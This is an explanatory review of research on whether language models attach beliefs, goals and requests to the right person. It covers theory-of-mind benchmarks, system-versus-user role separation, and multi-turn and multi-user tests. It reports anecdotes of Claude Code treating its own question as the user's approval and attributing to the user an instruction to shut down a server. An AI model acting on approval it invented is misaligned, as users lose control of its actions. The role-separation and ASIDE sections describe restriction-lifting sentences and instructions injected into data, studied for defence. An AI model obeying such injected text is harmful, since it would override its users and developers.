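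On questions with two people, such as where Ann thinks Bob thinks the key is, most wrong answers gave Bob's own belief instead of Ann's view of it. On questions with four people, the models often answered a shorter version of the question that left out the people named last. This mistake accounted for 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's.

The researchers hid individual paragraphs from the model's attention to see which ones it used. When the answer was right, hiding the paragraph that supported it made that answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When the model had answered a shorter question instead of the one asked, the paragraph relevant to the shorter question mattered most in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other, and hiding the paragraph it should have used had little effect. These errors therefore came from retrieving evidence about the wrong person's view, not from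 misreading the right evidence. This resembles a lookback with the wrong pointer, although the study didn't test for pointers.

A practical remedy was to have the model write a record of each person's perspective and let a separate program work through the question one person at a time. On questions designed to defeat shortcuts, accuracy rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. The remaining errors show that much can still go wrong while the model is writing the records.

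### Are goals studied as closely?

There has been much less research on how models track who wants what than on how they track who believes what. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), an early proposal covering both, suggested that a model trained on text by many different people might come to represent what each writer believes and wants. It also proposed a way to tell beliefs and desires apart inside a model. A belief should depend strongly on what the writer has observed, while a desire should be independent of those observations but strongly related to what the writer does.

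Researchers have since studied goals inside models, but mostly the model's own. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next step. When they copied this output into a half-written program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96% of cases, so the output represents the step itself rather than the words used to write it.

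The model seemed to keep re-reading the user's instructions and comparing them with the code written so far, rather than carrying this goal forward from token to token. The researchers tested this with a larger set of 250 heads. When they replaced what those heads read in the instructions with a different task, the model switched to the step from that task about 94% of the time. When they changed what the heads searched for, to make the model behave as if it had finished a different set of steps, they got the predicted effect only 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads.

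This resembles a lookback, since the model returns to the original text for each step. But there is only one list of instructions and one agent carrying it out, so the model can't confuse one holder's goal with another's. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also from 2026, has the same limitation, since its probes recovered a single agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned moves.

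Some tests, such as those in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), include questions about other people's desires as well as their false beliefs. In one example, a coach books an outdoor field and plans to go inside only if there is lightning, and the model has to say where the coach wanted to practise. As with Noor, only one person's mind matters, and there is no competing wish that the model could attribute to the coach by mistake.

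The tags that link people to countries and foods may well link them to stated goals too, because "Ann wants tea and Bob wants coffee" has almost the same form as "Ann drinks tea and Bob drinks coffee." But people often reveal their goals only through what they do, and a model would then have to infer a goal before it could link it to anyone.

Researchers could easily adapt the beer experiment to test goals. In one story, Ann wants the key in the drawer and Bob wants it in the car. In another, Bob is mentioned first and wants the key in the cupboard, while Ann wants it in the garage. Researchers would copy the pointer from a question about Ann in the second story into the model's processing of the first. If the model then named the car, where the second character, Bob, wants the key, goals would depend on order of mention as beliefs do. A harder version would leave the wishes unstated and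 show Ann and Bob moving the key, so that the model had to infer both goals and keep them apart.

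## Do models keep beliefs with the right holder in behavioural tests?

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models, so they study how these models track beliefs by asking them questions about stories. The standard method is the false-belief test, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for children in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Children from about the age of four correctly answer that Sally will look in the basket.

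A model that answers "the box" may have attributed Anne's belief to Sally, which would be a binding error. It may also have overlooked Sally's absence, which would be an inference error, or just reported where the marble is. This story doesn't let us tell these explanations apart, because Anne's belief matches the marble's actual location.

Correct answers are ambiguous too, because the model may remember the story from training, name the first place mentioned, or assume that characters in such tests are always mistaken. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives an example of the last problem. Llama 2-70B got a perfect score on a test about social blunders, but the right answer was always that the speaker hadn't known something. When the researchers added stories in which the speaker probably did know, they found that the model's apparent superiority was illusory.

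Some newer models show a similar pattern. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) used reworded Sally–Anne-type stories, in some of which the character's belief is true. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o did the reverse, getting 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. Testing with only false-belief stories would have made o3-mini look almost perfect.

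### The early dispute

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares this to the level of a nine-year-old. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

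Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the tests, such as using a transparent bag of popcorn, that caused GPT-3.5 to fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also found that models' success broke down under minor changes. Both results suggested that the models were matching familiar patterns.

Ullman's examples have been public for years, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four passed the ordinary Sally–Anne test and did well on five of the seven kinds of alteration. None reliably solved the other two, which involved transparent containers and objects placed on top of furniture instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called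 this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although Adu would see the flower after returning to the room.

Claude made an inference error: it gave Adu the belief that Adu had on leaving, and failed to work out that one glance would change it. So these alterations are a good test of whether a model understands what people can see, but a poor one of whether it confuses one person's belief with another's.

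### FANToM

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of stories. Its 256 conversations are small talk among several people, some of whom leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. The model is given the conversation and asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. The correct answer is that she doesn't know.

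Other questions about the same fact ask the model to list everyone who knows the breed, or to say yes or no for each person. All of them depend on working out who heard what. Kim and colleagues therefore also reported how often a model got every question about a fact right:

| Who answered | Every question right |
|---|---|
| People (computer science students) | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), reasoning in writing | 26.6% |
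| GPT-4o | 11.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37.9% |
| o1-preview | 44.4% |

The first two rows come from Kim and colleagues, and the rest come from the 2025 study of reasoning models, which may have set up the test differently. The gap between people and models is too large for a difference in setup to explain.

Models did better at choosing between two descriptions of Kailey's belief than at listing who knew the breed. This is suspicious, because working out what Kailey believes requires knowing whether she heard what the breed was. Kim and colleagues call such successes illusory.

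When the models listed who knew something, they more often included people who had missed it than left out people who had heard it. This could be a binding error, in which the model gives Kailey the knowledge that belongs to Linda and the others, or it could equally be an inference error, in which the model overlooks that Kailey had left for coffee. As in the Sally–Anne test, the wrong answer about the dog matches both the truth and what everyone else believes, so the score can't distinguish the two errors.

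Scores for 2026 models are harder to interpret. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested a range of models on 11,117 questions from FANToM and other benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally in the average. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 70.9%, slightly below a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 71.6%. Belief tracking probably improved in those years, but the study counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so the format of the answers may have affected the scores as much as their content.

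Helping the model keep records produced better results. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) had GPT-4o track the situation explicitly in a formal planning language. With an added checking step, the model correctly answered 80% of FANToM's questions about who knows what. This score counts each question separately, which is a much easier standard than requiring correct answers to every question about a fact.

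### Generated stories

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a given model gets wrong. It builds the stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. A character may also watch an event unseen, or miss it while distracted by a phone. The program records what each character knows after every action, so the correct answers don't depend on a language model's judgment.

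GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0% to 75%, depending on which actions the stories included. Both did worst on stories about moving objects and much better on stories about private conversations. The program selected these stories because the model failed them, so the scores are weak evidence of how often it would fail on ordinary text.

Sclar and colleagues found that the models also struggled with plain questions about where things were. A model that has lost track of the apple will get Anne's belief about the apple wrong even if it never confuses Anne with anyone else. But ExploreToM is useful for studying binding because it labels a question "interesting" if naming a different person would change the correct answer. A model can't answer many such questions correctly if it ignores whose belief they are about.

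In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) checked eight popular benchmarks for shortcuts by asking a language model to suggest simple rules and then testing them. They found shortcuts in four, including FANToM and ExploreToM. Belief questions were more vulnerable to shortcuts than intention questions, because a rule about where objects are can often answer a belief question.

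Training on such data can teach the shortcut. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on ExploreToM raised its accuracy on that dataset from 49.5% to 96.4%, but its score on another set of belief stories, Hi-ToM, fell from 38.5% to 32.5%. If the model had learned to track beliefs, its Hi-ToM score should have risen too.

### Nested beliefs

Hi-ToM consists of questions like "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?", but a high score is weak evidence that a model has tracked everyone in the chain. Zhong and colleagues found that naming the place where the object was when the first person in the question left gives the right answer to 95% of the questions, and to 99% of those with three or four levels. This rule ignores everyone else in the chain.

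De Haan and colleagues used less formulaic stories about friendships and misunderstandings. In one, Hannah says that Ama thinks Matthias has a crush on Hannah. Asked whether Ama thinks Matthias believes that Hannah likes him, Claude identified that the question reverses who likes whom and correctly answered no. With reasoning turned on, it got every question in this test right, including those with five levels of nesting. GPT-5 made only one partial mistake, and R1 did slightly worse.

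Grok 3 mini merged what the two characters knew in a two-level Sally–Anne story. This is closer to a binding error than the other mistakes in the study, but it happened in only one of three stories.

In FANToM, weaker models did worse when questions involved more people. Mistral 7B got 35.5% of questions right when they involved two people, such as what Linda thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog, but 25.1% when they involved a third. Written reasoning reduced this gap to less than three points, and GPT-4 had almost no gap even without it. *Beyond Belief Nesting*, which traced errors to evidence about the wrong person, suggests that longer chains of beliefs about beliefs still cause errors in newer open models that answer without reasoning.

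### When the user is the one who is wrong

A model that can track the beliefs of characters in a story may still have trouble with the beliefs of the person talking to it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this called KaBLE, and the team published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The test has 13,000 questions built from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half true and half altered to make them false. A typical question is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

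Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.2% on false beliefs, but its score dropped to 63.6% when the question became "Do I really believe that X?"

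The models had much less difficulty with other people's false beliefs. Newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) were right 95% of the time when the believer was someone like James or Mary, but 62.6% of the time when the believer was the user. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, when the believer was a third person, accuracy fell from true to false beliefs by only 1.6% for newer models and by 15.5% for older ones.

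James Zou, the senior author, concludes in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. In his example, a user tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't answer the question.

### Binding error or habit of correcting?

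The results for James and Mary show that the models can attach a false belief to its holder, which is evidence against a binding error. The questions about the user also mention nobody else whose belief the models could have mistakenly attributed to the user. The simplest explanation is that the models treat these questions as requests to check the claim.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this on ten open models. They added a reminder that the job was not to check facts but to answer the question about the user's stated belief. The table shows accuracy on "I believe that X":

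| Model | X true | X false | X false, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

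The models had probably registered what the user believed, since one sentence would hardly have such an effect otherwise. Their written reasoning supports this. In a sample covering 18 ways of expressing a belief, the models checked whether the claim was true in about 43% of responses. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

The wording of the belief also affects accuracy, as it would if the models were fact-checking. With "I seriously doubt that X", the models were more accurate when X was false (69%) than when it was true (54%). Someone who doubts a false claim is correct, so a model that judges whether the user is right would say yes. In the largest models, "I am 80% confident" lowered accuracy little, but at 100% confidence accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

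Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim as the models wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the user's false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its ability to recognise false claims fell slightly, from 83% to 80%. The other nine models gained little or nothing, so this is weak support for a general explanation.

The evidence from the reminder is incomplete because the right answer to every question was yes, so the reminder might just have made the models more agreeable. A good check would be to have the user state a false belief and then ask "Do I believe that Y?", where Y is the corrected version and the right answer is no. Even so, the pattern for doubted claims is hard to explain unless the models were fact-checking, and most of these failures look like use errors. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

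### A test that isolates binding

To measure binding errors, a test has to link each kind of mistake to a different wrong answer. Suppose a story states outright that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and Bob thinks it is in the car. The key is really on a hook, and the story also mentions an unrelated cupboard. Swapping the names "Ann" and "Bob" produces a second version with the same words and facts, but with the beliefs switched between the two people. In both versions, the experimenter asks where Ann thinks the key is, and half of the stories give Bob's belief first.

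Here are invented results for two models that each answer 1,000 of these questions, half from each version:

| Answer about Ann | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's belief (correct) | 880 | 880 |
| Bob's belief | 96 | 20 |
| The real location | 12 | 80 |
| The cupboard | 12 | 20 |

Both models score 88%, but they make different errors. The number of "cupboard" answers shows how often a model names an unrelated place from the story. Model A gives Bob's belief 96 times and the cupboard 12 times, so about 96 − 12 = 84 answers (8.4%) suggest that it confused the holders. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about 20 answers either way. For Model B, the difference is zero. It mainly errs by reporting reality instead of belief, which better binding of beliefs to holders wouldn't fix.

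Model A might favour the word "car", in which case its 96 errors would all come from the version in which Bob thinks the key is in the car. If 50 came from that version and 46 from the other, a preference for "car" could explain only a few of them. Comparing the two sentence orders would reveal any preference for the last place mentioned.

The count would separate confusion between people from other causes of failure, which FANToM's scores can't do. But even a clear result wouldn't show whether Model A had stored the beliefs with the wrong people or only retrieved the wrong belief. ExploreToM could provide a harder version of the test, because its program already records what every character believes and could check whose belief each wrong answer matches.

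### Reading about people and dealing with them

All of these tests give the model a finished text and ask questions about it. In a 2025 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that most such benchmarks are broken because they don't test whether a model adapts to a new partner. A model might correctly predict what its partner will do and still not adjust its own behaviour. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes this argument as going further than earlier criticism. Models are also often inconsistent from one question to the next, whereas we expect a person who passes a false-belief test to use the same understanding elsewhere.

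*AURA* (2026) describes a system that asks questions to find out what a partner needs. On 400 FANToM questions, the three methods it compared all scored between 59% and 62%, so asking more questions brought no real benefit. Because the conversation already contained everything the model needed, FANToM can't show whether a model is good at finding out what someone thinks. The low scores do show that having all the information was not enough for the model to answer reliably.

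Reading comprehension is a large part of what matters for binding. A model that summarises an email thread or a witness statement also works from a finished text, with no partner to adapt to. FANToM's strictest score partly addresses the complaint about consistency, because a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a fact correctly. The criticism is stronger when someone uses a benchmark score to predict how a model will behave as an assistant or negotiator.

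*DialToM* (2026) comes closer to testing that kind of use by giving models a profile of a speaker's mental state and asking them to predict how the conversation will continue. In a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5's reasoning made no use of the profile in five. Gemini 3 Pro more often compared each possible continuation with specific parts of the profile. Ignoring the profile is a use error, even if the model would have answered direct questions about the speaker correctly.

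The holder-swap test could also require the model to act on Ann's belief. Instead of asking where Ann thinks the key is, the experimenter could ask the model to write her a short message that helps her find the key and explains why it isn't where she expects. The message should mention the drawer in one version and the car in the other. If the model answered direct questions correctly but mentioned Bob's mistaken belief in the message, it would have failed to use the information it had about Ann.

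## Do models keep track of who is speaking and what the user wants?

In a chat, the people whose wishes matter are often the ones writing the text. The model receives all the messages as a single stream of tokens. Software adds a speaker label to each message. The label consists of a few special tokens that show whether the text comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool such as a web search. Another special token marks the end of the message.

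Suppose Ann pastes in an email in which Bob requests two train tickets, and she asks the model to summarize it in two lines. Both requests appear under the label "user", but Ann wants the model to act only on the second. If she then writes "Actually, make it three", the model has to change the number of lines in the summary, not the number of tickets. To do this, it must bind each request to the person who made it and each revision to the request it changes.

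The label gives limited help. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) that only a few tokens carry information about the source, and that their influence is likely to fade over a long text such as a novel. Since a word starts out as the same vector wherever it occurs, the model has to work out from the context whether the system, Ann or Bob wrote "ticket".

### Shortcuts for telling speakers apart

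A model should sometimes respond differently to the same sentence depending on who wrote it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this with assistants whose system message ruled out certain kinds of advice. They added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the user's message or the system message. A GPT-3.5 model that they had fine-tuned to give the system message priority correctly refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message, but it also refused 99.2% when the sentence was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the model had refused 100% and 74% respectively. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to react to the sentence regardless of who wrote it.

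Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be read in two ways. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "hypothetical" rather than a discussion of immortality.

The training helped, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions regardless of their label. Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model rely on this shortcut much less. On one set of user messages that conflicted with the system's instruction, the share of correct replies rose from 33% to 96%.

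The retrained model used another shortcut, treating whatever came first as the instruction. In one test, the system message contained an instruction to check the user's message for a password, while the user's message contained a different request. The model followed the system message every time. Putting general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction lowered accuracy to below 50%, although all the text was still in the system message. Blank tokens in the same place also made the model fail, as did changing only the position numbers it receives for each token. So the problem was the instruction's distance from the start of the text, not the meaning of the added remarks.

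Making the labels more distinctive had little effect. Renumbering the positions, as if a few hundred tokens separated the system message from the user's, worked better. This changes the position of every token in the user's message, so the model depends less on a label that may be far away. With the original training data, accuracy on the conflicting messages above rose from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Google's Gemma-2-9B. It didn't help everywhere, and on an easier set Llama's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. The tests also used only one system message and one user message, which is much simpler than a long conversation.

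Probing work from 2026 found that writing style can outweigh the label in how a model represents the source of a text.

### Marking the source on every token

Another approach is to build the source into each token's vector before the first layer. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to every token:

input vector = token vector + source vector.

Wu and colleagues' method marks text with one of four source vectors, for the system, the user, outside data and the model's own output. These vectors are much like binding IDs, except that the software supplies them, so the model doesn't have to work them out. On two benchmarks of whether models follow the higher-priority instruction when other text conflicts with it, the method raised average accuracy by up to 15.75% and 18.68%. It was trained and tested only on conversations with a single reply, so the results don't show whether it would help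 a model distinguish its own earlier messages from the user's.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors instead. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, such as the text of an email, the method takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and turns every pair (x, y) into (−y, x), a rotation of 90 degrees. The dot product of the old pair and the new one is

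x × (−y) + y × x = 0,

so the word "translate" in an instruction and the same word in an email start out with vectors at right angles to each other. The rotation leaves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between data tokens unchanged, which preserves the relationships between words within the email.

Zverev and colleagues measured the effect of rotation on 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. They added an unrelated instruction to either the instructions or the data, and a model scored well if it carried out the added instruction only when it was among the instructions. Compared with ordinary models that had special tokens and a written explanation to mark the two parts, rotation raised the score by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The rotated models were about as useful as the ordinary ones on most measures. Their training included no practice at resisting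 misplaced instructions, so the gain probably comes from the rotation itself.

In the same test, adding a source vector in the style of Wu and colleagues did not consistently improve results. The two teams used different models, training data and measures, and each found that its own method worked, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Both methods depend on the software tracking where each piece of text came from. An email program can do this easily because it fetches the emails itself. But when Ann pastes Bob's email into her own message, the software treats it all as coming from one source, and the model still has to work out from the wording which request is Bob's.

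### When a model takes its own words for the user's

In *Claude mixes up who said what*, published in April 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, attributed its own messages to the user. Claude told itself that the typos in Dwyer's text were intentional, published the text, and then insisted that Dwyer had said they were. Dwyer also cites a Reddit user to whom Claude attributed an instruction it had written itself, "Tear down the H100 too", which meant shutting down an expensive server. In an example from another reader, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

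Dwyer blames the harness, the software that runs the model and assembles the stream of tokens. He suspects that it labels some of Claude's internal messages as the user's. Claude would then be reading the labels correctly, which would explain its confidence. After his post spread, several readers doubted this explanation because people had reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT. The mistake also seemed to happen more often as a conversation approached the maximum length the model can handle. That would fit a model losing track of labels, but harnesses also tend to rearrange long conversations more.

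These anecdotes don't show how common the mistake is. The token stream from one of these sessions could show whether the harness or the model caused the error in that case. If Claude's message appears there with the user's label, the harness mislabeled it. If the message has the assistant's label, the model made a binding error by attributing a real message to the wrong speaker. A wrong label alone doesn't easily explain the case of the question about committing progress, because a question isn't approval, even when the user asks it.

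A model can also rely too much on the label. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies in some conversations with unrelated text of the same length. In one case, the model described its "earlier replies" as garbage and apologised that something had gone wrong. It hadn't written them and they didn't sound like it, but they had the assistant's label. The experiments on slots found no separate place for what users state about themselves, so the label may be one of the few cues a model has to whose statement it is rereading.

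### Requests spread over several messages

Even a single user may spread a request over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and split each into short messages. In one maths problem, the first message asks how long it will be before a boy called Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

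A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or no pieces were left. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models, on tasks that also included writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, describing tables and summarising documents.

Every model did worse on every task when the request was split across several messages than when it came all at once, and the average score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on tool calls fell from 97.8 to 36.3 out of 100. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message scored 95% as well as they did on the original wording, so breaking the request into pieces accounted for little of the drop.

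Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and compared the best runs with the worst. The best scores fell by 16% on average, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

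Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested more recent models, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported losses on the same six kinds of task ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete requests but did not have the smallest loss.

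Simulated users may make the problem look better or worse than it is. They always supply all the information eventually, which real users may not. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that simulated users also never object when the model makes a wrong assumption, as many real users would.

### Early guesses, old answers or misplaced requirements?

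The losses could come from a binding error, where the model fails to connect the pieces of a request, or from guessing too early or sticking to an earlier answer.

Models that guess early tend to do clearly worse. A model that answers the snowball problem before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, since 60 ÷ 20 = 3. But 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. In coding and maths conversations, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. The low score for early guessers is more striking because any correct answer ended the conversation, which gave them more chances to be right. Harder problems could still explain part of the difference if they also lead models to guess earlier.

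Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information, on the four kinds of task with a clear right answer:

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
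| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

When the last message repeats everything, the model no longer has to gather the pieces from different places. But GPT-4o recovered only 17.5 of the 31.8 points it had lost compared with the single list, and some of that recovery may be due to the extra attempt. A failure to connect the user's messages therefore can't explain the whole loss. Something else in the conversation still lowered the model's score, and the obvious candidate is its own earlier replies.

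Li and colleagues tested this by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks with a clear right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures (14.7%). Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since repeated runs of the same conversation in a related experiment didn't always have the same outcome. The effect also varied by task, raising scores on tool calls by 22 points and lowering them on code by 13, presumably because earlier code is often worth building on. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match each reply's original length gave almost the same average result, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

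Liu and colleagues argue that models fail because they misread what the user intends. When they gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation, its average score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. When a second model instead rewrote the conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 73.9. This is good evidence against simple forgetting. They also claim that larger models can't solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information. That doesn't fit this benchmark, because the user has supplied everything by the last message, and the same models do well when they get the same pieces as a list.

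The rewriting may have worked for a reason more closely related to binding. One rule that Liu and colleagues' system derived for the rewriter was to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. This would help if the model had been mistaking its own guesses for the user's requirements. Laban and colleagues suspect the same confusion, because longer replies contain more assumptions and were usually associated with lower scores. If so, the three explanations describe stages of one process, in which the model guesses a missing detail, the guess stays in the conversation, and the model later treats it as something the user asked for.

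None of these experiments tested that last step directly. After a failed conversation, a researcher could ask the model to list every requirement and who stated it. If the model's own guess appeared in the list as the user's requirement, this would suggest a binding error. If the list was correct but the answer still followed the guess, that would be a use error.

Training can remove most of the loss in performance, at least for small models and simple maths. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as its original version would if it saw the whole request in one message. The models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in behaviour, not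 ability. That seems right in that the models could already do the maths, but the training may also have improved how they keep track of the user's requirements.

### When the user changes the request

The split tasks mostly leave out real changes of mind. Their pieces add to one another and make sense in almost any order, whereas "use the other method instead" cancels an earlier instruction. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel) presents a benchmark of conversations that covers four abilities, including remembering instructions and reliably editing earlier versions.

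Huang and colleagues found a real conversation in which a model mishandled a revision. The user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map, and three messages later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new version. In binding terms, it replaced the method without treating the setting as part of the old one.

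To estimate how often earlier replies cause such problems, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had generated in 150 real conversations. It flagged 104 (14.3%). The most common problem, found in 39 cases, was continuing with an earlier approach despite what the user had just asked for. In one story, a model confused a new location the user had introduced with an earlier one, which looks like an ordinary binding error.

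When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text and generated new answers, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases that they retested. This shows that the length of the conversation didn't cause the problem, but little else, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in the text. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often led to better answers than keeping the full text. The summaries still show what a follow-up refers to, but leave out many of the details that the model might carry over.

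### Several users in one conversation

If Ann and Bob share an assistant, their messages usually have the same label, "user". The model has to rely on names in the text, or on software that identifies the speaker, to track who prefers what, who may approve what, and who told it a secret.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a test of permissions, in which several people with different levels of authority make requests, some of which conflict. The model first has to select the requests that should stand, then write a response that satisfies all of them. Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 on selection and 57.9 on execution, while Grok-3-Mini scored 68.2 and 88.4. The two scores use different measures, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but the opposite patterns suggest different weaknesses. Grok often chose the wrong requests, whereas Qwen usually chose well and then failed to meet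 at least one of the conditions, which is closer to a use error. Across the benchmark's three tests, the best model, GLM-5.3, averaged 90.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 87.0.

When a model makes the wrong choice in the selection step, it may have made a binding error by attaching a request to the wrong person, or it may have attributed the request correctly but ranked the wrong person's authority higher.

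For preferences, *AFA* (2026) simulates two residents who take turns using the same device, each following up on their own earlier questions. It counts a reply as correct if the reply fits the asker's profile better than the other resident's, after allowing for the question's topic, so the count measures confusion between people fairly directly. The proposed system identifies the speaker and keeps a separate history for each person, so the model doesn't have to separate the histories itself. This wouldn't work for a group discussion in which people respond to one another.

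Private facts are harder to handle because the model must track who may hear them as well as whom they concern. In *MuPPET* (2026), an assistant that has one user's private information writes messages that a whole group will see. The benchmark also scores how useful the messages are, because an assistant could protect every secret by saying nothing.

*VoxPrivacy* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that process speech, includes a control test to check whether models fail because they can't follow two speakers. One person states a harmless fact and another asks about it. Most models did well, and the study concludes that they struggle instead to handle who is speaking and what is sensitive. But a model could pass the control by remembering what was said without keeping track of who said it.

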